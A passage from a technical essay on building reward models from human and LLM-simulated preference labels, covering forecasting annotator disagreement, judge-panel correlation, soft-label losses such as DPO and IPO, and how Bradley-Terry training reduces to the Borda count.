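The effect of reasoning depended on the model's training. Reasoning first improved the forecasts of conventional chat models, which are trained on human preferences, in 70% of comparisons on the high-disagreement items. Ni's team also tested models trained to reason through rewards for verifiable answers, as in mathematics and coding. These models beat the conventional ones in only 18% of comparisons on the same items. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. On randomly chosen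 items, the results were mixed.

A possible explanation comes from 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on verifiable answers, and its conventional counterpart gave different forecasts. Ni and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that in 85% of cases DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way. The conventional model's reasoning focused on the annotators' different backgrounds.

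Whether a model should reason before answering therefore depends on whether the developer asks for a verdict or a forecast. Reasoning first makes the probabilities behind a verdict more extreme, but it can improve a forecast, at least in a conventional model.

The forecasts were still poor on the task closest to a reward model's. On HelpSteer2 pairs with high disagreement, and with no examples in the prompt, the average error was 27 points for conventional models without reasoning, 20 points with reasoning, and 24 points for the models trained on verifiable answers. Always answering "50%" would miss a 3–2 split by only 10 points, which suggests that the forecasts were often too one-sided or favoured the wrong answer, though the same strategy would be far off on pairs where people agree. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation between forecast and actual variance averaged between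 0.14 and 0.18 for the three kinds of reasoning. With so few raters per pair, the actual variance is noisy, which lowers the correlation. Adding five examples to the prompt made the forecasts less accurate in every comparison on this dataset.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may forecast better, but one did poorly in a recent test. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how 100 annotators had divided over whether the first sentence in each of 3,113 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The model put roughly 24 of every 100 votes in the wrong category, about three times the error from using one half of the annotators' votes to predict the other half. Its stated confidence in its predictions averaged above 90 out of 100.

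### Simulated people

A developer can have the simulator answer as a retired widow in Seoul, then as a student in California, and so on, and count the verdicts instead of asking for the share directly. The count estimates how the simulator's verdict changes with the description of the rater. It matches the human share only if the descriptions cover what divides people and the simulator's verdicts change as real people's would. In the three-country study of policy choices, the simulated answers still lacked most of the human variance after age, sex and politics were added to the prompt.

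An older approach varied the simulated raters without giving them identities. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%), but its answers varied much less than people's. The team therefore built 13 simulated raters with different models, prompt formats and examples, and flipped a random 25% of the resulting labels.

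To measure variability, they calculated how often one rater's choice differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the 13 simulated raters, and 0.43 once they added the flips. The human raters were already fairly uniform, since the team had kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time.

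The flips add disagreement everywhere, even where people almost all agree. On both example pairs, a simulator that picks A 98 times in 100 picks it 74 times after 25% of its choices are flipped. By the measure Dubois et al. use, its variability is then 0.34 on each pair, close to the 0.35 they found for people. Real people would score 0.47 on the contested pair and 0.02 on the agreed pair. A developer who checked only the average could conclude that the noisy simulator was realistic, although its variability would be wrong on both pairs.

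With the noise, simulated experiments reproduced a problem that also appears with human labels, where training too hard against the reward model makes the policy worse. The problem disappeared when the labels came from the single GPT-4 prompt, so those experiments would have misled researchers about how long to train.

The noise did harm when the goal was to train a policy for people to use. Human evaluators compared each policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. They preferred the policy trained on noisy labels 43% of the time and the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt 50% of the time. The rate was 44% for the starting model and 55% for a policy trained on human labels. Random flips can make the overall amount of disagreement realistic, but they give the reward model no information about which pairs people disagree on.

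### Panels of different models

If ten models judge each pair, the developer can use the fraction that choose A as the label. The precision of that fraction depends on how strongly the models' votes correlate. Suppose each vote has variance v and any two votes have correlation r. The average of k votes then has variance

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Independent votes would give v / k, so the k judges are worth only

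k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.8, this is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more judges barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1 / r, which here is 1.25.

Measured correlations are lower than 0.8, but high enough to matter. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 sentence pairs of the kind Lail used, and counted a judgment as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. On 1,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, they were worth 2.0. Written reasoning raised the correlation on the sentence pairs to 0.46, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten open-weight judges was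 worth 3.5.

Even a unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably fix this. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each joined models from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

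Making the models independent would solve only part of the problem. A thousand fully independent models would give a precise estimate of the share of models that prefer A, but that share could be far from 60% on the contested pair. For labels, it matters more whether the panel splits where people split. In Kohli's data, the correlation between the panel's spread and the annotators' spread was 0.30. This fits the earlier finding that variation across models carries some information about human disagreement, but the correlation is too weak to treat the panel's split as a human share.

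### Combining a forecast with human votes

Votes from people are the most reliable extra input, and a developer who has a few can combine them with the simulator's forecast. Lail treats the forecast as if it were a certain number of votes already cast, w:

label = (w × forecast + votes for A) / (w + total votes)

The developer fits w to the votes already collected, so that simulators with better forecasts get more weight. For GPT-5.6 Terra on the sentence pairs, the fitted w was about five.

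Suppose the simulator forecasts 75% for A on the contested pair and 96% on the agreed pair, and ten people vote on each, splitting 6–4 and 10–0. If w is 5, the labels are 65% and 99%. Without votes, the labels would equal the forecasts, which already separate the pairs, though the first is 15 points too high. With 100 votes on the contested pair, split 60–40, its label is 61% and the forecast hardly matters. The right weight for questions about values could be much lower than 5, and has to be estimated from votes on such questions.

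The simulator's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a fitted weight. Lail also had the model predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the weighting, and 15 when the description was so informative that the model's predictions were almost exactly right.

Lail also compared ways to choose which items get extra votes. When a tenth of the items got them, choosing the items whose estimates rested on the least evidence removed 83% more error than choosing those whose predicted split was closest to even. People may simply disagree about the near-even items, and more votes will not change that. A simpler rule, choosing the items with the fewest votes, did about as well as choosing those with the least evidence.

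With enough votes, a developer can also train a model to predict how human votes will split. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training the judge to match the distribution of human ratings instead of a single verdict. Ni and colleagues tried this idea by training two small language models on the share of annotators who chose each label. On the emotion datasets, the small models beat the best of the much larger prompted models. On HelpSteer2's high-disagreement pairs, their average errors were 9 and 11 points, about the same as always guessing 50% on a 3–2 split. On randomly chosen pairs, the correlation between their predicted variance and the actual variance was 0.00 and 0.02, so they had learned essentially nothing about which pairs of chatbot answers divide people.

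## Fitting the reward model: from one-sided labels to large margins

A label influences a reward model only through the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a pair whose label for answer A is p, the Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the reward model gives to A, calculated from the margin. If the margin grows slightly, the loss changes at the rate q − p. It falls as long as q is below p and rises once q is above p, so it is lowest where q equals p. That happens at a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)), wherever the label came from.

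A label of 60% therefore gives a margin of 0.41, and a label of 98% gives 3.89. A reward model that learns 3.89 for the contested pair has fitted its data perfectly. The mistake is in the label, so more training or a larger network won't correct it.

A developer can detect the mistake by checking the reward model's loss on human votes as well as its accuracy. At a margin of 3.89, the average loss over 100 people's votes on the contested pair is 1.58. The correct margin gives a loss of 0.67, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.69. Accuracy is 60% at either margin, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

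A hard label is worse because the loss has no minimum. With p = 1 the rate is q − 1, which is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always reduces the loss. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that a model can only reach a target of 1 with an infinite gap between the scores. The size of this rate falls quickly, from 0.02 at a margin of 3.89 to 0.0009 at a margin of 7. If training could adjust one pair's margin independently, the margin would keep growing until the developer stopped training, with each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually adding about 2.3.

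### What limits the margin when labels are hard

Early stopping is the simplest way to limit the margin. The final margin then depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, not on how many people prefer A.

A penalty can keep the best margin for a hard label finite, as Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) show in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model reads a few example preferences before it judges a pair, and it predicts a distribution over the probability that A wins. Training penalizes the model for moving this distribution away from a uniform prior. If the penalty has weight λ, the best margin for a recorded win is ln(1 + 1/λ), which is 0.69 when λ is 1 and 2.40 when λ is 0.1.

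Setting λ to 2 would give the contested pair its correct margin of 0.41, but would give the agreed pair the same margin. Like clamping, the penalty limits every win by the same amount. Hong and colleagues mention that a developer with annotations for a particular pair could give that pair its own prior, though such data are hard to collect. If the prior were the votes of 100 people, 60 for A and 40 for B, and λ were 1, the best margin for the contested pair would be 0.42, determined almost entirely by the human votes.

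The third limit is that a reward model can't set each pair's margin separately. All pairs share the same network, so similar pairs tend to get similar margins. Suppose the training data contain 100 questions much like the one about ageing parents, and one person judges each. About 60 of the hard labels will favour the answer that affirms the duty and 40 will favour the other. A model that treats these questions alike will settle near 0.41, even though every single label is a plain win. This is how a dataset with one human vote per pair can still carry information about disagreement. If the simulator labels the same 100 questions, about 98 of the labels go the same way, and the shared margin is 3.89. (A large enough network can also memorize the pairs one by one, and then the margins grow without limit again.)

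### Individual votes and their average

Developers with several votes on each pair can train on each vote separately or on the average. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the two are equivalent because the loss is linear in p. For example, 60 losses with p = 1 and 40 with p = 0 average to exactly the loss with p = 0.6, so the best margin is 0.41 in both cases.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Any labels give the same expected loss as long as they average to the human share for every pair. For example, raters could choose between "better" (1), "same" (0.5) and "worse" (0). If 20% call A better on the contested pair and 80% call the answers the same, the average is again 0.6.

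The expected loss is the same, but finer labels are less noisy, which matters when data are limited. Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on four versions of the same labels, ranging from plain wins to exact probabilities. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, exact probabilities raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.9% for one model and from 82.4% to 87.0% for the other. But the probabilities came from a larger reward model, so the experiment shows that finer labels transfer that model's preferences more efficiently. It doesn't test whether 60 in 100 people would prefer an answer when the larger model puts the probability at 60%.

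A simulator violates the condition about averages. Training on its 100 separate verdicts is equivalent to training on a single label of 98%, so the contested pair ends up with a margin of 3.89 either way.

A second experiment by Liu's team shows how far hard labels can inflate a margin. They varied the fraction of tied pairs in the training data and measured each model's loss against the larger model's probabilities. With no ties, the model based on Gemma had an accuracy of 93.6% but a loss of 6.48, more than nine times that of a model that always answers 50%. With ties in a quarter of the data, its loss fell to 0.60 and its accuracy rose to 94.7%. The other model's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the two Gemma-based models, although the one trained without ties was far too confident.

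### Reward models trained on real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on human votes produce smaller margins where people disagree. Using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's vote. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models to predict the raters' 1-to-5 scores.

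The table gives the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model assigned to the answer it preferred on test pairs. For the regression models, it gives the average gap between the two predicted scores.

| How people voted (pairs in MultiPref; HelpSteer2) | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes | Regression, combined scores | Regression, all scores |
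|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner (127; 298) | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Mostly called it a tie (141; 117) | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Diverged (178; 147) | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Diverged strongly (74; 69) | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| All test pairs (500; 576) | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 0.68 | 0.57 |

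The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was slightly more certain about pairs that divided people (diverging pairs) than about pairs on which they agreed. Training on all votes lowered certainty by 12 or 13 points for both groups and left them about equal. On HelpSteer2, certainty was 3 or 4 points lower for diverging pairs than for agreed pairs, but in every column it was higher for the strongly diverging pairs than for the diverging pairs as a whole.

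Training on all the votes still helped. The MultiPref model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 76.2%, but its preferences matched only 66.3% of individual votes. The model trained on all votes gave an average of 64.7% and matched 64.8%, so its average certainty was almost exactly right, as the derivation predicts. But it reached that average by lowering its probabilities on all pairs, including those where no rater rejected the majority's choice, for which its average of 67% is far too low.

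Zhang and colleagues tested the separation directly by using the size of the margin to predict which pairs had strongly divided people, treating a small margin as a sign of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all votes on MultiPref, and 0.482 and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. The regression models scored 0.488 and 0.481.

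With only about 70 strongly diverging pairs in each test set, these results are too close to 0.5 to show that the margin points the wrong way. They do show that an auditor can't find the divisive pairs by looking for small margins. (Models that predict a spread of scores did better on the same data, with 0.65 at best.)

### Why using all the votes was not enough

The equality between separate votes and their average applies to pairs in the training data. For a new pair, the reward model has no votes and must predict from the text whether people will disagree. This seems hard to learn from datasets of this size, as Ni and colleagues also found with their small models.

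A reward model may make matters worse because it scores each answer separately, and the margin is just the difference between the two scores. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the longer answer when it has 100 extra words, and that the model learns to add 0.41 to the score for every 100 words. An answer with 300 extra words then gets an advantage of about 1.22, which corresponds to 77% of people preferring it. But people who like short answers don't stop liking them when the other answer gets longer, so the real split may still be 60/40 or closer.

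Length and formatting were among the most common causes of disagreement in both datasets. Pairs that differ greatly in length or formatting probably divide people most, and their scores will also differ most. This would explain why strongly diverging pairs got such large margins, but Zhang's team did not test this explanation.

A small margin is ambiguous even when it is correct, because the margin should be zero both for two nearly identical answers and for two answers that split people 50/50. In the table, the pairs that most people called ties have the lowest certainty in every column, so the reward models had learned to recognize answers of similar quality. Like the judge model that Zhang's team tested, they had not learned to recognize disagreement.

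### What different losses do with a 60% label

Suppose now that the developer has the correct label of 60% for the contested pair. Whether training respects it depends on the loss.

Much of the research on this uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons. An answer's score is beta times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The margin is the difference between two answers' scores. The usual version applies the Bradley-Terry loss to this margin with a hard label, so it has no finite optimum either. Raising beta doesn't help, because an infinite margin requires an infinite change in the policy's log-probabilities whatever beta is.

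Azar and colleagues analysed this weakness and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error. IPO sets a fixed target gap of 1/(2 × beta) between the two answers and penalizes the policy for going above or below it. Both methods have conservative variants that accept soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares these with a new "geometric" family. The table shows where each loss is lowest, where T is IPO's fixed gap.

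| Loss | Label 60% | Label 98% | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (rounds the label to a win) | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Conservative DPO | 0.41 | 3.89 | No limit |
| Geometric DPO | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| IPO (rounds the label to a win) | T | T | T |
| Conservative IPO | 0.2 × T | 0.96 × T | T |
| Geometric IPO | T | T | T |

Conservative DPO is the Bradley-Terry loss with a soft label, so its loss is lowest when the margin between the two answers equals the label's log-odds. Conservative IPO multiplies its target margin by 2p − 1, where p is the label's probability, so a 60% label gets one fifth of the full target. Both methods therefore push the answers less far apart for the contested pair than for the agreed pair.

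Geometric DPO works differently. It replaces the probability of the winning answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, and does the same for the losing answer with the weights swapped. For a 60% label, the winner's term is A^0.6 × B^0.4 and the loser's is A^0.4 × B^0.6, where A and B stand for the probabilities of the two answers. Dividing one by the other leaves (A/B)^0.2. The same happens to the reference model's probabilities, so the whole margin gets multiplied by 0.2:

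loss = −ln(q′), where q′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × margin))

The derivative of this loss with respect to the margin is −0.2 × (1 − q′). It is negative at every finite margin, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. At a margin of zero, the derivative has a magnitude of 0.1 for geometric DPO and 0.5 for ordinary DPO, so the margin initially grows more slowly with geometric DPO.

Geometric DPO's force also fades more slowly as the margin grows, so it exceeds that of ordinary DPO with the same beta once the margin passes about 2.5. At a margin of 3.89, geometric DPO pushes the margin up with a force of 0.06, three times that of ordinary DPO, while conservative DPO pulls it down with a force of 0.38. This difference matters if the policy has already learned too large a margin from other, similar pairs, because conservative DPO would correct it while geometric DPO would slightly increase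 it.

Geometric IPO does limit the margin, but the limit is wrong for this purpose because it doesn't shrink for contested pairs. A 60% label gets only 4% of the usual weight but keeps the full target T, so the pair has less influence on the policy while still pushing it toward the same margin.

### The geometric-averaging experiments

Despite this, the geometric losses produced the policies with the highest win rates. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on summaries of Reddit posts, on two sets of conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness, and on Plasma Plan, a set of plans for everyday tasks. The table shows how often each policy's answer beat one from the larger PaLM 2-L.

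| | Plasma Plan | Helpful | Harmless | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 16.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 17.2% |
| Geometric DPO | 85.5% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 19.3% |
| IPO | 56.2% | 91.1% | 80.4% | 20.4% |
| Conservative IPO | 55.2% | 90.2% | 81.9% | 19.7% |
| Geometric IPO | 58.7% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 21.9% |

Conservative DPO did worst of the three DPO methods on everything except the summaries, but it was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the labelling model preferred. The researchers call this an objective mismatch. In their view, a policy may accurately reproduce a distribution of preferences even though its most probable answer has a low reward, and at temperature zero the policy produces only that answer.

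No person took part in these experiments, so they don't show that fitting the human share makes a policy worse for people. PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels, wrote the answers that the policies had to beat, and judged the results. A label of 60% here records PaLM 2-L's uncertainty. The researchers treat a label near 50% as a sign that the two answers are about equally good, in which case it makes sense to ignore the pair. But on the contested pair, people have opposite views about which answer is better, and a win rate from a single judge can't measure whether a policy reflects both.

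The researchers' simulator, PaLM 2-L, also gave one-sided labels, concentrated between 95% and 100% on the original pairs in the Reddit, helpfulness and harmlessness data. To get enough moderate labels, they had to create new pairs by pairing the winning answers with PaLM 2-L's own. A developer who uses a simulator's probabilities for ordinary data in any of these losses will therefore be training mostly on nearly hard labels.

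### Remedies that act on the margin

Other methods limit margins by changing the labels, the loss or the finished scores. They require different amounts of information about the human share.

Ordinal labels depend most directly on raters' forecasts being right on average. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer, so each rater has to forecast the population's preference. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off. Averaging helped there because people's errors largely cancelled out, whereas a simulator's repeated answers all share the same error. Liu and colleagues similarly note that training on another model's labels reduces noise but adds that model's bias.

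Margin matching uses ratings of each answer instead of a share. Kim and colleagues multiply the difference between the two ratings by a constant, then convert the result into a soft label with the logistic function. For one dataset, the ratings came from GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 10. If it rates A at 9 and B at 5 on both of the running examples, a constant of 1 gives both pairs a label of 98%, and a constant of 0.1 gives both 60%. The method can distinguish the pairs only if the rating gap is smaller where people disagree, and there is no reason to expect a simulator that strongly favors one answer about duty to parents to rate the two answers closer together. Kim's team chose the constant by validation accuracy, which measures whether the model picks the right winner, not whether the margin is correct.

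For their other dataset, they calculated each answer's rating as its positive votes on Reddit minus its negative ones. The votes come from people, but the subtraction discards how much those people disagreed. An answer with 500 votes for and 480 against gets the same rating as one with 20 for and none against.

Margin matching seems to train better chatbots. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Reddit data scored 7.23 with margin matching and 6.49 with ordinary DPO. The model had scored 6.84 before either, so DPO made it worse. With GPT-4's ratings as training data, the gain was smaller, from 7.40 to 7.53. A finite target evidently doesn't guarantee good answers, since IPO scored only 6.50 on those data, although it beat DPO on three of the four PaLM tasks above.

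Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) try to estimate the disagreement itself. In *Beyond the Binary*, they keep the original human choice as a hard label and collect ten extra verdicts on each pair from Llama-3-70B, sampled with some randomness "to mimic the variability of a group of annotators". From these they calculate a number m, which is 1 if the ten verdicts are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly, and change the loss to

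loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(margin − m))))

The loss now gets small only when the gap between the two answers' rewards exceeds m, so training pushes the rewards apart less when the verdicts are split.

The effect is limited even with perfect information. Ten human votes that split 6–4 on the contested pair and 10–0 on the agreed pair would give m values of 0.2 and 1. The loss would then have equal gradients on the two pairs when their margins differ by 0.8, whereas the correct margins differ by 3.48. Because the label is still hard, neither margin has a finite optimum. The simulator's verdicts usually give both pairs the same m, since all ten favour A 82% of the time on either pair. The method therefore needs verdicts that split where people split, though it can tolerate errors in the exact percentages.

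The extra term helped a little in the experiment. Three people looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many of 10 people would prefer each answer. On the 106 prompts with more than one correct answer, the reward model's predictions differed from these estimates by an average of 26 percentage points without the extra term and 23 with it. On the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, the error barely changed, at about 16 points. The estimates were themselves forecasts, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for varied human preferences.

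The newest approach needs no human share and no retraining. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that policies learn to exploit these differences. Their method scores each answer several times while randomly switching off a small part of the network, and uses the variation to identify scores that are probably close enough to count as equal. It groups those answers together and replaces each score with its group's rank, such as 1, 2 or 3.

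The first test used prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. For one widely used reward model, the share of equally good pairs that received nearly equal scores rose from 42% to 53%, while the share of good answers that clearly outscored bad ones fell from 99% to 97%. For another, the first share rose from 41% to 79% and the second fell from 97% to 83%.

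They then trained policies on the original and the grouped scores and tested them on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses. In one comparison, average accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with grouping, but the three training runs varied so much that the drop doesn't count as significant.

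None of this separates the contested pair from the agreed pair. The variation in score when parts of the network are randomly switched off reflects how stable the score is, and a reward model trained on thousands of one-sided labels can give stable scores. If both pairs have a margin of 3.89 and the same variation, the method either merges the answers in both pairs, which loses the correct answer about the temperature, or ranks A above B in both, which keeps the false consensus about the duty to parents. Viswanathan and colleagues also assume that average preferences between equally good answers should usually be equal, and treat departures as artifacts of things like personal context or bias. That is reasonable for Wimbledon winners, but in the question about the duty to parents, the personal context is what people disagree about.

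### Reward models' scores on opinion questions

So far the evidence about real reward models comes mainly from chat data, where disagreements are often about style. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) looked at opinions directly. It gave seven open reward models survey questions with each possible answer, and converted their scores into percentages with a formula that, for two answers, is the same as the Bradley-Terry rule. It then compared these percentages with those of the human respondents. The questions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans.

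The comparison runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Against all PRISM respondents, the seven models scored between 0.732 and 0.930. The scale is lenient. On a question that splits people 60/40, a reward model that gave one answer 98% would still score 0.57, and one that gave every answer the same score would get 0.91. A high match may therefore mean only that a model gives different answers similar scores. Elle's results also can't show how common false consensus is, because that would require the margin on each question.

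The seven models ranked demographic groups in a similar order on OpinionQA, whether they scored high or low overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and hardly consistent for US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also tried to steer the scores towards particular groups by describing the group in the prompt, but found no evidence that this overcame the biases.

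If different reward models tend to favour the same groups, averaging their scores won't restore the missing views. Averaging simulators with correlated errors has the same problem.

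## What one score per answer cannot show: hidden context and the Borda count

Even if a developer collects human votes on every pair, records them as soft labels and picks a loss with a finite optimum, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, and a single set of scores can't describe people who want different things. What the scores represent depends on how training combines the votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out that training combines them by the Borda count, an old rule from voting theory.

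### Preferences that depend on something hidden

In the standard account, each answer has one utility (a number for how good it is), and raters' choices reflect it with some noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead write the utility as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, anything that affects a comparison but isn't part of the reward model's input. On the contested pair, z is mostly the rater's identity. Answer A has the higher utility for 60 people in 100, and B does for the other 40. But z could also be the instruction a rater had in mind, the day of the week or a momentary slip.

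Once z is fixed, the choice is simple. The rater picks the answer with the higher utility, or either one at random if they are equal. The data don't record z, so the reward model learns only from the average over contexts:

p(a, b) = share of contexts where u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share of ties

When z is the rater, this is the human share. It does not depend on the size of the difference between the two utilities, so someone who slightly prefers A and someone whom B would seriously harm each add one vote for A.

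### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other available answers. Siththaranjan's team prove that Bradley-Terry training scores one answer higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover all pairs equally often, and a model that can give each answer any score. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when everyone prefers the same answer.

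This follows from the gradient of the loss, which for a single pair is q − p, the predicted probability minus the actual share. An answer's score affects every pair the answer appears in, so at the best fit these differences must sum to zero across its pairs (ignoring the penalty). Each answer's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins against every opponent, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this identity to Zermelo and name Bradley and Terry among those who later rediscovered it.

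With only two answers, the Borda count is just the human share, and the margin on the contested pair is 0.41 as before. A third answer can change that. Suppose answer C declines to take a position on the duty to parents. Of 100 people, 60 rank the answers A, B, C, another 30 rank them B, C, A, and the last 10 rank them C, B, A. (The resulting shares are those of a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues.)

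| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 46% |
| A or C | 60% | 74% |
| B or C | 90% | 76% |

The Borda counts are 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C, so the reward model scores B highest. The model's margin for A over B is −0.15, although 60% of people prefer A to B. A wins both of its head-to-head votes but comes second because B does so well against C. This happens even with correct labels and complete data, because three scores have only two independent margins, and two margins can't match three arbitrary shares.

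The order also depends on which answers are in the data. Adding two paraphrases of B puts A back in first place, with 60% against 57.5%, though nobody's preferences have changed. As noted in Halpern's survey, language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies in a dataset reflects sampling as much as preferences. One remedy in the survey is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

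Real reward models follow the theorem only approximately, because all the scores come from one shared network. The survey describes a proof that, as a result, a fitted model that computes its scores as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A.

### Votes and benefits

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm of ignoring strength of preference with the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

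Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, a share that the researchers suggest, and add some invented units. Each high-income user loses 1 unit by reading about a grant they can't get. Each low-income user gains 20 units by learning how to pay for college. The average effect of showing the information is

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

Showing it therefore gives higher average utility. But leaving it out wins the comparisons 80 to 20, and the reward model scores leaving it out 1.39 higher. That margin matches the votes, yet a policy trained on it would withhold information that is very valuable to a fifth of its users.

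If low-income students gained only 2 units, the votes would be the same but the average would be −0.4, so the majority's choice would be the better one. The break-even gain is 4 units, and we can't tell from the votes whether the true gain is above or below that. Siththaranjan's team prove that this limit is general. In their proof, one answer is worth 0 to everyone. The other is worth either 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Votes split evenly in both cases, but the second answer's average is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. So no method that learns from comparisons alone can always rank answers by average utility, however many comparisons it gets.

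For most ordinary noise distributions, the learned order still matches the order of average utility if hidden context only adds noise to each answer's average utility, and the noise is independent between answers and has the same distribution for all of them. Slips and mild differences in taste may come close to meeting this condition. The college-aid example doesn't, because individual utilities for showing the information differ from the average by −4.2 for most users and by +16.8 for the rest, while those for leaving it out don't differ at all. Value questions will probably break the condition too, because utilities vary much less for a cautious answer that mildly suits everyone than for a forthright one that people love or hate.

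A small experiment shows how heavily the Borda count can penalize an answer whose utility varies widely between contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues used numbers between 0 and 1 as the answers, and made each answer's average utility equal to its number. Below 0.8, the utility was the same in every context. From 0.8 up, it was double the number in half the contexts and zero in the other half. The scores learned from comparisons closely matched the Borda count, not the average utilities. A divisive answer with an average utility of 0.9 has the same Borda count as an uncontroversial one at 0.4.

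This doesn't mean developers should always aim for average utility. Averaging assumes that one person's unit of utility is comparable to another's, and the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much average utility a method can lose

So far, raters have always picked the answer they like better. Real people probably choose less consistently when they care less, so their votes carry a little information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this helps. They put every utility between 0 and 1 and gave each person a separate Bradley-Terry rule, in which the probability of preferring a to b is the logistic function of s × (u(a) − u(b)). People choose more consistently when s is larger.

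Even then, a method can miss the best answer. Suppose s is 5 and one special answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of people and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for the remaining 80%. The minority pick the special answer 99% of the time, but the majority reject it only 62% of the time because the difference matters little to them. Every pair therefore splits about 50/50, although the special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08.

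Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the one a method achieves its distortion. When each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

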